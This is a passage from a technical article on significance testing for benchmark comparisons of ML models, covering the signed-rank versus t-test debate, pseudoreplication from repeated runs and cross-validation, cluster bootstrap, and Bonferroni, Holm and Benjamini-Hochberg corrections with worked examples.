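In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) computed more than 500 million p-values from a different simulation and reached the opposite conclusion. The t-test and permutation test kept to the stated false-positive rate, while the signed-rank test exceeded it, and by more as the number of queries grew.

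The explanation is probably that the two groups simulated equally good systems in different ways. Parapar and colleagues drew both sets of results from the same model. Swapping the two labels then changes nothing, so the differences are symmetric and the signed-rank test's assumption holds exactly, as Urbano pointed out in 2026. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic gave both systems the same distribution of scores but let them do well on different queries, as A and B do in the 50-task example, so the differences can be lopsided.

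In *Testing the tests*, Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2021) ran a new simulation based on the ranking of documents and again found the signed-rank test the most reliable. They argued that the rival simulation favoured the t-test because it drew scores from standard families of distributions chosen in advance.

Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021), in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*, checked this against 125 million of the earlier p-values. The t-test did equally well whether the simulated scores came from standard families or from flexible curves fitted to the data. The results depended instead on how the two systems' scores were related. One of the 11 formulas for that relationship, the Tawn copula, was asymmetric and accounted for 22% of the simulated pairs. For average precision, a common measure of search quality, the signed-rank test's estimated false-positive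 rate on these pairs was 15.2%.

This exposed a flaw in the earlier simulation, because the other ten formulas removed any skewness in the real data. But the flaw had favored the signed-rank test, so correcting it would strengthen the case against the test.

*Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) is the most recent study on Parapar's side. It compared three, five or ten systems at a time and recommended the signed-rank test with a correction for multiple tests, which detected the most real differences. Without a correction, the signed-rank test gave more false positives than the t-test in every setting. The paper describes the null hypothesis as equal mean scores, but its simulation again drew equal systems from one model, so it could not show what happens when the means are equal and the differences are skewed.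 The signed-rank test also had the most power on real TREC data, where the study treated averages over hundreds of queries as the truth.

### Are equal means the right null hypothesis?

Urbano's argument is strongest when people care about the mean. A company that runs a search engine wants good results on average over its queries, and it scores them all with the same metric. It would not gain from a model that is slightly better on 49 queries and useless on the fiftieth.

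In a table of unlike benchmarks, however, differences on separate data sets may not be commensurable, as Demšar suspected. If they are not, their average has no clear meaning, and neither does the hypothesis that it is zero. A researcher might reasonably want to know which model is likely to do better on the next task. In the 50-task example that is B, so a test result favouring B is not an error for this question.

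The choice of test can reverse a conclusion. In the earlier five-task example, model A is ahead of model B by 0.01 on four tasks and behind by 0.85 on the fifth. If each of the five stands for 20 tasks, the signed-rank test favours A with a two-sided p-value of 0.008, while the paired t-test favours B with a p-value below 0.0001. Both results are significant, but the t-test assesses the mean difference, whereas the signed-rank test uses the ranks of the differences.

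Papers often blur these questions by printing average scores beside signed-rank p-values. The Multi-Comparison Matrix of Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues puts both in one cell. A reader who sees a higher mean in bold will conclude that the mean is significantly higher, but the signed-rank test supports that conclusion only if the differences are roughly symmetric.

### How far the criticism applies to benchmark tables

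The number of tasks matters most. Urbano's worst results for the signed-rank test come from samples of 500 or more, and a table with one row per benchmark usually has well under 50. At that size, the excess of false positives is small unless the differences are very skewed. The t-test can also give too many false positives in small samples. With five tasks and a skewness of 3, it gave false positives in 13.6% of Urbano's simulations, while the signed-rank test never gave a significant result.

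The differences between C4.5+m and C4.5 have a skewness of about 1.1, which would put them in the most skewed quarter of TREC pairs. The long tail is on C4.5+m's side because of its large gains on lymphography and rheum. If the true mean difference were zero, a tail on that side would mean many small losses and a few large gains for C4.5+m, and the signed-rank test would tend to favour plain C4.5. Skewness therefore can't explain why the test favoured C4.5+m, and the t-test favoured it too.

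Tables with one row per question can have thousands of rows, and with that many, a small asymmetry in the differences is enough to make the signed-rank test misleading. Questions marked right or wrong avoid this problem. The difference between two models on each question can only be −1, 0 or 1, so if their means are equal, wins and losses are equal in number and the differences are symmetric. With graded scores, such as the share of unit tests passed or a judge's mark out of ten, the differences can be asymmetric even when the means are equal.

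Asymmetric differences between two models' scores do not bias the rank-sum test as long as the scores have the same overall distribution, as in the 50-task example. If the distributions differ, the test can favour a model whose mean is no higher, and in either case it ignores the pairing. Switching to it therefore does not solve the problem for someone who rejects the signed-rank test because it does not test means.

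Urbano would prefer that researchers fit models that account for several sources of variation at once, and does not recommend the t-test for every case.

### Two analyses of 57 DNA data sets

Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, analysed the same differences with both the signed-rank test and a regression model. They compared five neural networks trained on DNA sequences with a much simpler method that counts k-mers, which are short strings of DNA letters, on 57 data sets covering tasks such as recognising where a cell cuts and rejoins genetic messages. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

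Their regression was a *mixed-effects model*. It estimates an average difference for each network and gives each data set its own offset, to allow for data sets on which all the networks do unusually well or badly. In the table, positive differences favour the network over k-mers. Civale and colleagues adjusted the signed-rank p-values for five comparisons.

| Network | Mean difference | Median difference | Wins, losses | Signed-rank p | Mixed-effects p |
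|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | +0.027 | +0.024 | 36, 20 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| Caduceus | −0.042 | −0.013 | 25, 32 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| HyenaDNA | −0.087 | −0.074 | 8, 49 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| DNABERT-2 | −0.108 | −0.095 | 3, 54 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Evo2 | −0.266 | −0.277 | 4, 53 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷ |

HyenaDNA, DNABERT-2 and Evo2 do worse than k-mers by both methods. NTv3, the only network with a positive average, has a significant advantage by the signed-rank test but not by the regression. Caduceus is significantly worse by both methods at the 0.05 level, but only by the regression at the 0.01 level.

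Much of the disagreement probably comes from the standard errors. The means and the mixed-effects p-values imply the same standard error, about 0.015, for all five networks. The regression therefore pooled the variation of all five, including Evo2, whose differences are far larger than NTv3's. The signed-rank test for NTv3 used only NTv3's 57 differences. If those are less scattered than the pooled ones, the regression overstates the uncertainty about NTv3.

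Caduceus shows the effect of testing a mean. Its average loss is three times its median loss, which suggests that a few data sets with large losses raise the average. The regression uses the full size of those losses, while the signed-rank test uses only their ranks. Civale and colleagues instead attribute the result to losses spread more uniformly across the data sets, but that is hard to reconcile with the gap between the mean and the median.

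On average, Evo2 loses by about two and a half times as much as DNABERT-2, yet their signed-rank p-values are nearly equal. Once a model loses on almost every task, larger losses hardly change the ranks.

The choice of baseline also affects these results. For each data set, Civale and colleagues chose the k-mer length that performed best, which gave the simple method an advantage unavailable in practice. They warn that the p-values apply only to that comparison. With the length fixed at six letters, k-mers beat NTv3 on 13 data sets instead of 20, and Caduceus on 26 instead of 32.

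## Repeated runs and related tasks counted as independent evidence

The rank-sum and signed-rank tests both treat each score as independent evidence, which is appropriate when each score comes from a separate, unrelated task. If a researcher enters five random seeds on one task as five scores, or if ten of the tasks use the same patients, the scores are correlated and the tests overcount the evidence. Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*.

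The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology, where sampling one location twice, even in different years, can be enough to cause the problem, according to *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*. The mistake is also common in other fields. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, estimated that it affects more than half of published experiments in some fields.

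### What extra rows do to a p-value

In the running example, C4.5+m and C4.5+cf each have one score on 14 data sets, and the signed-rank test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.055. If a researcher repeats the same table five times, making 70 rows, the p-value falls to about 0.00002, although the copies add no information about either model. The rank-sum p-value also falls, from 0.66 to 0.32.

Real runs can be nearly exact copies of one another. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) deliberately demonstrates the problem with real results. It compares two settings of a penalty on 90 pairs of scores, one for each combination of data set, training regime, seed and selection mode. The two selection modes are two readings of the same trained model, and counting all 90 pairs as independent overstates the sample size about tenfold. The signed-rank test finds a significant difference with all 90 pairs.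 When the analysis counts only the independent combinations, the average difference is the same size but no longer significant.

Researchers choose the number of runs, so pooling runs lets them choose the apparent sample size. Pooling would give a study with 100 repetitions 100 times as many rows as the same study with one, from the same data. Destefanis and colleagues found that repetitions in defect-prediction studies ranged from one, in 26 studies, to 100, in six. Most of these studies summarised their repetitions by a mean or median, which avoids this problem.

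The usual advice is to decide what counts as one independent observation before running any test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one simulated network, which count as one observation because they share a layout and a random seed. The guide recommends reducing each independent run to one number. A claim about many tasks also requires reducing each *task* to one number.

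Runs can also be nested inside other runs. MultiBERTs is a collection of 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from a different seed. Training each copy further with five more seeds would produce 125 models, but they would form 25 clusters, one per copy. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) therefore uses one of the five seeds per copy and counts 25 runs.

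### Two errors in opposite directions

When two models are evaluated on the same tasks, the rank-sum test gives too few false positives, as the calculation for one score per task showed. Counting repeated runs as independent evidence raises the false positive rate.

*Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* describes the same contrast with mice. If each mouse receives treatments A and B once, its two measurements are alike because they come from the same animal, but ignoring this does not raise the false-positive rate. If each mouse receives both treatments twice, the two measurements under A also resemble each other. Treating all four measurements as independent can then produce too many false positives if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about more than that one mouse.

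A score table with repeated runs has both kinds of dependence at once. To find the combined effect, split the variation in a model's scores into three independent parts:

- *Task variance*, T, comes from some tasks being harder than others for both models.
- *Interaction variance*, I, comes from each model having its own strong and weak tasks. It stays the same in every run.
- *Run noise*, E, is new in each run.

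Suppose two models are equally good on average over all possible tasks, and each runs S times on n tasks.

1. An unpaired test treats all nS scores of a model as independent, each with variance T + I + E. The nominal variance of the difference between the two means is therefore 2(T + I + E)/(nS).
2. In reality, task difficulty cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. Run noise averages out over nS runs and contributes 2E/(nS).
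3. Interaction averages out only over the n tasks, since a model's weakness on one task recurs in each run. It contributes 2I/n, which equals 2SI/(nS).
4. Dividing the true variance by the nominal one gives

(S × I + E) / (T + I + E).

The rank-sum test uses ranks instead of scores, but the same ratio holds approximately if T, I and E describe the variation in ranks. With one run per task, the ratio reduces to the earlier result of 1 − r, where r is the rank correlation between the two models.

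If the task accounts for 0.90 of the variance, interaction for 0.08 and run noise for 0.02, the ratio is 0.08S + 0.02. The table gives the false-positive rates for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level with many tasks. The last two columns are for a paired test that treats each pair of runs as a separate pair. Pairing removes T from the nominal variance, so the ratio for the paired test is (S × I + E)/(I + E).

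| Runs per task | Rank-sum: true/nominal variance | Rank-sum: false positives | Paired: true/nominal variance | Paired: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | one in ten million | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.6% | 4.2 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.98 | 4.8% | 9.8 | 30% |
| 20 | 1.62 | 9.8% | 16.2 | 34% |
| 100 | 8.02 | 28% | 80.2 | 43% |

The rank-sum test changes from too cautious to too lenient at about 12 runs, where its false-positive rate is correct only because two errors cancel. The change would come after three runs if the interaction share were 0.30 and the task share 0.68, and after more than 30 if they were 0.03 and 0.95. A researcher who doesn't know these shares can't rely on the errors cancelling.

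A paired test has no such protection against false positives. Its false-positive rate is correct with one score per task, but pooling just two runs per task raises it to 11%. Following the usual advice to replace the rank-sum test with the signed-rank test can therefore produce many more false positives if every run is still kept as a row.

The inflation depends on the interaction term, I. If two models were equally good on every task, I would be zero, and no number of runs would raise the rank-sum ratio above 1. Pooled runs are therefore reasonable evidence that two models differ on the tasks at hand, as in Ortin's comparison of Gemini and Qwen. But almost any two models differ on a fixed set of tasks, and enough runs will make the difference significant.

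### Why folds and random splits overlap

Many repeated scores in machine learning come from cross-validation, which reuses the same data in every round. In ten-fold cross-validation, each model trains on nine tenths of the data, and any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, so an unusual group of examples will affect most of the trained models in the same way.

*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* compared a neural network with older methods by pooling the predictions from five folds into one McNemar's test. After a reviewer objected, the researchers acknowledged that any two training sets shared three of their four folds, which could inflate the apparent significance. They now treat the pooled result as exploratory.

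Repeated random splits overlap even more, because their test sets can also share examples. If each split uses 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, two training sets share about 80% of their examples and two test sets share about 20%.

Thomas Dietterich found in 1998 that a t-test on 30 random splits gave far too many false positives. He proposed five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation instead. Each repetition splits the data in half, then trains on each half and tests on the other, so the two training sets share no examples. This gives two differences between the models' error rates per repetition, and the spread between them gives a variance estimate, s². The test statistic is the first difference from the first repetition divided by the square root of the average s², with five degrees of freedom. Using only one of the ten differences in the numerator reduces power but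 avoids averaging correlated numbers.

In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio kept the random splits and corrected the variance. Their correction assumes that comparing two models on J splits gives J differences, any two of which have the same correlation ρ.

1. If each difference has variance σ², the average has variance σ²[1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J].
2. The sample variance of the J differences estimates only σ²(1 − ρ), because correlated numbers lie closer together.
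3. The sample variance must therefore be multiplied by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) to give the variance of the average. The ordinary t-test multiplies it by 1/J.
4. No one can estimate ρ from the J differences alone, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the share of the data in the test set. The multiplier becomes 1/J + n₂/n₁, where n₂ is the size of the test set and n₁ that of the training set.

They also proposed a more cautious method that estimates the variance from separate halves of the data. This method tends to overstate the variance because the models train on fewer examples.

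The correction for random splits is large. The last column below shows how many independent splits would give the same precision. Researchers often apply the same formula to cross-validation, although its derivation assumes random splits.

| Scheme | Scores per model | Ordinary multiplier | Corrected multiplier | Equivalent independent splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
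| ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 4.7 |
| ten-fold cross-validation, ten times | 100 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| 20 random 80/20 splits | 20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

Adding more splits shrinks only the 1/J term in the variance. With 80/20 splits, even a million of them reduce the variance no more than four independent ones would. In a test on 20 such splits, the correction lowers a t-value of 4 (p = 0.0008) to 1.6 (p = 0.12). The correction uses an approximation for ρ, so its estimate of the uncertainty is better but still not exact.

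Switching to a rank-based test does not correct for dependence between repeated runs. *A Multi-Label Classifier for Predicting the Most Appropriate Instrumental Method* compares classifiers on the accuracies from ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation and cites the dependence between samples as a reason for choosing the signed-rank test over a t-test. The signed-rank test allows the two models' scores in one round to be dependent, but like the t-test, it assumes that the rounds are independent of one another.

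Cross-validation is still useful for estimating a score. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports that it reduces the variance of benchmark results surprisingly well. The study's tests compare models by seed rather than by fold, and each seed redraws the data, the splits and the training randomness together. Zeng and colleagues point out that the problem of correlated folds is unusually easy to fix, since the solution requires a different test or evaluation procedure but no new data.

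### A matrix of p-values near 10⁻³⁴

Pseudoreplication can produce extremely small p-values in a heatmap. Bhat and Szczuko (2025), in *Impact of canny edge detection preprocessing on performance of machine learning models*, trained nine classifiers to tell whether a hand-drawn spiral came from a healthy person or someone with Parkinson's disease. They compared pairs of models with Mann-Whitney U tests and show the p-values in a matrix. The matrix includes several such values, among them 1.9 × 10⁻³⁴ and 2.2 × 10⁻³⁴. Bhat and Szczuko conclude that in these pairs one model consistently outperforms the other.

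These p-values are so small almost entirely because each model has 100 accuracies from ten-fold cross-validation. If all 100 of one model's accuracies are higher than all 100 of another's, U is 10,000, which is 12.2 standard deviations above its mean. The normal approximation then gives a p-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁴, and a few ties lower it slightly. The smallest values in the matrix are about as small as the method can produce with 100 scores per model. They show that all or nearly all of one model's accuracies are higher than the other's, but not by how much. If each model had only ten scores, and all of one model's were higher than the other's, the exact p-value would be 0.00001.

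The 100 scores are far from independent. If they come from ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, they are equivalent to about eight independent splits under Nadeau and Bengio's formula.

The images are not independent either. The training collection has 72 spiral drawings. Bhat and Szczuko made 71 altered versions of each drawing by rotating, shifting and flipping it, which gave 5,112 images. They ran the significance tests only on enlarged collections like this one, because the original collections were small.

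The ten-fold procedure, as Bhat and Szczuko describe it, balances healthy and Parkinson's images in each fold but does not keep versions of the same drawing together. If the 5,112 images were split at random, each fold would contain about seven versions of each drawing, and the training data would contain the other 64 or so. The models would then be tested largely on altered copies of drawings they had trained on. This might help explain why k-nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the training images most similar to it, had the highest accuracy on the enlarged collection, about 92%. Random forest reached about 90%, a difference equivalent to one or two of the 72 original drawings. The collection also has 30 separate test drawings, which Bhat and Szczuko did not use.

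It is also unclear what the cells compare. The stated null hypothesis is that two versions of the *data*, one of them processed to bring out edges, do not differ, but the discussion treats the cells as comparisons between models. The accompanying matrix contains values of Cliff's delta, which is the same as the rank-biserial correlation. The value for decision trees against decision trees is 1, which Bhat and Szczuko interpret as identical performance, but a model compared with itself on the same scores would give 0. A value of 1 would make sense if the rows are models trained on one version of the images and the columns are models trained on the other. In that case, a tiny p-value may reflect the image processing as much as the choice of model.

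There is only one task. The p-values measure how reliably the same ordering of models would recur if someone reshuffled the same images, so they are not evidence about drawings by new patients.

### Twenty splits on each of 59 tasks

Verma, Kandoi and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology*, used a more careful design, but overlapping data still limit how far its p-values can be trusted. They compared NeuroFM, an image model they trained for brain tissue, with five general pathology models on 59 tasks, such as staging Alzheimer's disease from microscope slides. For each task they made 20 random 80/20 splits and used the same splits for every model. They trained twice on each split and averaged the two results, so the second run did not count as a separate observation.

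They then ran signed-rank tests on the 20 pairs of scores for each task, adjusted the p-values for multiple tests and plotted them as heatmaps. A plus or minus sign in a cell shows whether the row model is significantly better or worse. Lighter colours mean lower p-values, the reverse of a common convention.

NeuroFM was significantly better than the best competing model on 12 tasks, and on seven of them Verma and colleagues report p-values below 0.00001. With 20 pairs, an exact p-value that small requires a model to score higher on at least 18 of the splits. But by the formula for random splits, the 20 splits provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. A consistent lead on them is good evidence that NeuroFM does better on those slides, but weaker evidence that it does better on slides from other patients.

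NeuroFM's 12 wins come from four slide collections, so they are not 12 independent successes. Five are diagnoses, including Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia and normal brain, on one collection of 1,704 slides from 1,164 patients. Four concern Alzheimer's-related changes in slides from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, two concern movement disorders in 518 slides from Columbia University, and the last is recognising regions of the hippocampus. If NeuroFM suits the way one laboratory stains or scans its slides, it could win several tasks for that reason alone.

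### One score per task

Averaging repeated runs before testing, as Demšar did, avoids counting them as independent evidence. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) do this in *ScoringBench*, which compares models that predict numbers from tables. They run five-fold cross-validation for each model on 101 data sets, then average the five folds into one score per data set and metric, a step they call "essential to avoid pseudoreplication". Without it, each model would have 505 scores per metric instead of 101. The repeated runs still help, because an average of five folds is more precise than the score from one.

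Averaging also keeps a few heavily repeated tasks from dominating. López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, tested a small model for wide tables of molecular data on 46 tasks. Eleven tasks have 30 folds each and the other 35 have five, for a total of 505. If the researchers had pooled the folds, those 11 tasks would have supplied 65% of the rows. Instead, they averaged the folds within each task and ran signed-rank tests on the 46 averages, which gives every task the same weight.

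Averaging does not remove dependence between tasks. ScoringBench combines data sets from several public collections, and Landsgesell and colleagues drop duplicates by comparing names, which would miss the same data under two names. In *TabOmics*, for example, the tasks ALLAML and leukemia contain the same 72 patients, with gene measurements recorded as continuous numbers in one file and as categories in the other.

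López-García and colleagues state that their 46 tasks are not independent. Thirty-five of the tasks come from eight groups of cancer patients, and several tasks predict the same labels for the same people from different measurements. Counting each group once, and the 72 leukaemia patients once, leaves at most 18 separate sources of data. Some patients may also appear in more than one benchmark.

This matters for the closest comparison in the study, in which the strongest version of *TabOmics* beat the much larger TabPFN-3.5 on 32 of 46 tasks, with a p-value of 0.034 after Holm's correction for multiple tests. If the 18 sources divided in about the same proportion, 12 to 6, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.24. The sources might divide differently, so this is only an indication of how much it matters whether tasks or sources are counted. López-García and colleagues advise readers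 to treat the p-values as summaries of how consistent the results were across tasks, alongside the wins and median differences.

### Resampling whole groups

A researcher who can identify the groups has two options. One is to average the differences within each group and test the group averages. The other is to keep all the tasks and estimate the uncertainty with a *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Some groups will appear more than once and others not at all.
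2. Include every task from each group drawn, and compute the average difference between the models.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.03 on six tasks that all use one patient cohort. On four other tasks, each from its own cohort, the differences are −0.02, −0.01, 0 and +0.01. A's average lead over the ten tasks is 0.016. Resampling single tasks gives an interval of roughly 0.004 to 0.027, which suggests a reliable advantage. When the five cohorts are resampled instead, about a third of the resamples leave out the six-task cohort, and A's lead then usually disappears or becomes negative. The resulting interval includes zero, which is appropriate because nearly all the evidence for A comes from one cohort.

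*PhenoBench* (Sapir, Diament and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. It evaluates ten prediction methods in 160 settings, each combining a medical prediction task with a particular set of input measurements. The settings cover only 52 tasks, so many ask the same question with different inputs. The metric is R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains.

The six pretrained models had a median advantage of 0.0043 over ridge regression, a simple linear method. Resampling individual settings gave a 95% interval of 0.0029 to 0.0062. Resampling whole tasks gave an interval about 40% wider, from 0.0026 to 0.0072. Both intervals exclude zero, so the conclusion is the same here.

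The conclusion changes for a closer pair, ridge regression and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. Ridge regression won in 100 of the 160 settings. The signed-rank test gave a corrected p-value of 0.0078, and the sign test 0.025. When Sapir and colleagues averaged the settings within each task and tested the 52 averages, they no longer found a significant difference. A heatmap would therefore have had a dark cell for this pair if it were based on the 160 settings, but not if it were based on the 52 tasks. Sapir and colleagues treat the results for single settings as descriptions of the benchmark and base their main estimate on the tasks.

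The bootstrap can be unreliable with few groups, because they may not cover the full range of variation. In the simulations of *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 90.0% of the time even with 50 independent seeds, and 93.3% with 200. Resampling also can't represent groups that nobody collected. All 52 tasks in *PhenoBench* come from one long-term health study of more than 13,000 people, and Sapir and colleagues warn that the tasks share participants and have related outcomes. Resampling these tasks cannot show how the methods would compare in another population.

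## Correcting for many comparisons

Even when every p-value comes from a suitable test on independent tasks, a heatmap contains so many p-values that some are likely to be significant by chance. With ten equally good models and a real false-positive rate of 5%, an average of 4.5 of the 90 cells in a one-sided heatmap would be falsely significant. Making a separate heatmap for each combination of three metrics and four groups of tasks would produce 1,080 cells, of which an average of 54 would be falsely significant.

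The ordinary rank-sum test is already too conservative when the models are run on the same tasks, and correcting its p-values makes it more so. Pooling runs makes the p-values too small, and a correction can't fix that. For example, nine classifiers make 36 pairs, and multiplying a p-value of 10⁻³⁴ by 36 still leaves it below 10⁻³².

### Cells that share a model

The average number of false cells stays at 4.5 however strongly the cells correlate, but correlation changes where they fall. If model A happens to suit the tasks in the table, it will look better than all nine others. For equally good models whose scores have equal variances and equal pairwise correlations, the score differences behind "A beats B" and "A beats C" have a correlation of 0.5, because A contributes half of the variance in each difference. The differences behind "A beats B" and "C beats A" have a correlation of −0.5.

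False positives tend to cluster in rows and columns because the cells in each row or column share a model. With ten equally good models and many tasks, about 83% of one-sided heatmaps would have at least one dark cell at the 0.05 level, compared with 99% if the 45 pairs were independent. Five dark cells in one row may all result from one model's lucky scores, so they are weaker evidence than five dark cells from independent comparisons.

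### Which tests to count

Statisticians call the set of tests over which they control errors a *family*. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family, such as the 83% above. Authors differ in which tests they include in a family.

*CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering design, compares eight models on four levels of difficulty. It corrects the 28 pairwise comparisons at each level as a separate family. After correction, 17, 18 and 16 pairs remained significant on three levels, and none on the fourth, a structural simulation with fewer comparable results. The paper rightly treats that last result as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the models are equal. With four families at 5% each, the chance of at least one false positive across the study can be as high as 20%.

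López-García and colleagues use smaller families. Each contains the comparisons of one version of their model with all the others, for one metric and one set of tasks. This suits a paper about a new model, which doesn't need to test older models against each other.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects more strictly. Its example ranks nine models by accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking. But it corrects for all 36 pairs, because comparisons count even if a paper doesn't report them. After correction, three of the eight gaps were not significant. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1.3-point lead over Llama 3 8B, with a corrected p-value of 0.065. Without correction, a gap of that size at accuracies near 70% would have a p-value of about 0.02.

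Researchers can also reduce the number of comparisons by asking a narrower question. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) compares four ways of training four types of model. Comparing all 16 combinations would require 120 pairs for each benchmark and metric. The study first averages each training method's scores over the four types of model, which leaves six pairs.

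### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. With 45 tests and α = 0.05, a p-value must be 0.0011 or less to be significant. Equivalently, a researcher can multiply each p-value by 45, up to a maximum of 1, and compare this *adjusted p-value* with 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, their chances of being falsely rejected add up to m₀ × α/m, which is at most α. This argument doesn't require the hypotheses to be independent, although Demšar repeats a remark that the correction assumes they are. Correlation between tests only makes the correction somewhat stricter than necessary.

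Holm's procedure controls the same error rate and finds at least as many differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. That result and all later ones are not significant.

The later cut-offs can be looser because a false positive still requires a true null hypothesis to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, where m₀ is the number of true null hypotheses. Before the procedure first rejects a true null hypothesis, it has rejected only false ones. There are m − m₀ of those, so the cut-off at that point is at most α/m₀. The chance that at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α, again under any dependence between the tests.

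This guarantee covers dependence between *tests*, such as two cells that share a model, but not dependence between *tasks*, which makes the p-values wrong before any correction. Several of López-García and colleagues' tasks use the same patients, and they make this point about their own Holm-corrected results.

### Benjamini-Hochberg

In a large family of tests, limiting the chance of even one false positive greatly reduces power. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If every null hypothesis is true, every significant result is a false positive, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of at least one false positive. Otherwise it is lower, so controlling it can give more power.

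Their procedure also starts from sorted p-values:

1. Compare the i-th smallest p-value with i × q/m, where q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept.
2. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its cut-off.
3. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant, including any that missed their own cut-offs.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, illustrate the difference with a trial of a drug for breast cancer that had spread to the bones. The trial compared 18 outcomes, and its abstract reported six as significant without correction. Bonferroni leaves two of them significant, and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. For the ninth smallest p-value, the cut-off is 0.025 under Benjamini-Hochberg and 0.005 under a comparable family-wise method.

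The gain can matter in benchmark papers too. In Mazumder and colleagues' study, two of GPT 4.1 mini's p-values on leakage, 0.005 and 0.007, narrowly missed significance but would have been significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. Twelve of the 24 p-values were smaller, so the cut-off for these two would have been at least 0.027.

The original proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to tests with a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher test statistic for any true null hypothesis must never make high values of the other test statistics less likely. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, a set of MIT course notes, points out that their version also removes the requirement for continuous test statistics, which the Mann-Whitney statistic doesn't meet.

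Benjamini and Yekutieli say their theorem covers comparisons of many treatments with a single control. A one-sided heatmap of all pairs does not meet the theorem's condition, because the tests for "A beats B" and "C beats A" are negatively correlated. For a guarantee under any dependence, a researcher can divide q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 4.4 for 45 tests. This makes the tests much stricter to protect against unusual cases. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that produces the worst case "quite bizarre".

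The false discovery rate calls for caution because it describes the significant cells as a group. If 20 cells are significant at a rate of 5%, about one of them may be false, and it could be the one on which the paper's main claim depends. Demšar considers the rate less suitable for comparing learning algorithms because researchers must decide what rate to accept, but this is a weaker reason, since they must also choose α for a family-wise correction.

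### The C4.5 heatmap after correction

The six signed-rank p-values for the versions of C4.5 show how the corrections differ. The last three columns contain adjusted p-values, which can be compared directly with 0.05.

| Comparison | Uncorrected p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m and C4.5 | 0.011 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
| C4.5+m+cf and C4.5 | 0.016 | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.048 |
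| C4.5+m+cf and C4.5+cf | 0.030 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.061 |
| C4.5+m and C4.5+cf | 0.055 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.082 |
| C4.5+m+cf and C4.5+m | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| C4.5+cf and C4.5 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Three of the six comparisons are significant without a correction. None are significant with Holm's method, which stops at the first step because the smallest p-value, 0.011, is above 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Two are significant with Benjamini-Hochberg, because the second-smallest p-value, 0.0159, is below its cut-off of 0.0167, and the method then counts every smaller p-value as significant too, even though 0.011 is above its own cut-off of 0.0083.

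The result would change if the researcher had planned only the three comparisons with plain C4.5. Holm's cut-offs would then be 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and the p-values of 0.011 and 0.016 would both pass. This plan is reasonable for a study of whether tuning improves C4.5, but the researcher must make it before seeing the scores. If they chose the three comparisons afterwards, the other three would still belong to the family.

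The p-values are also so close to the cut-offs that the results depend on how the software computes them. If it drops the zero differences and counts all sign patterns instead of using the normal approximation, the two smallest p-values become 0.007 and 0.012. Under Holm's procedure, the first is then significant because it is below 0.0083, but the second is not because it is above 0.010.

### When there are too few tasks

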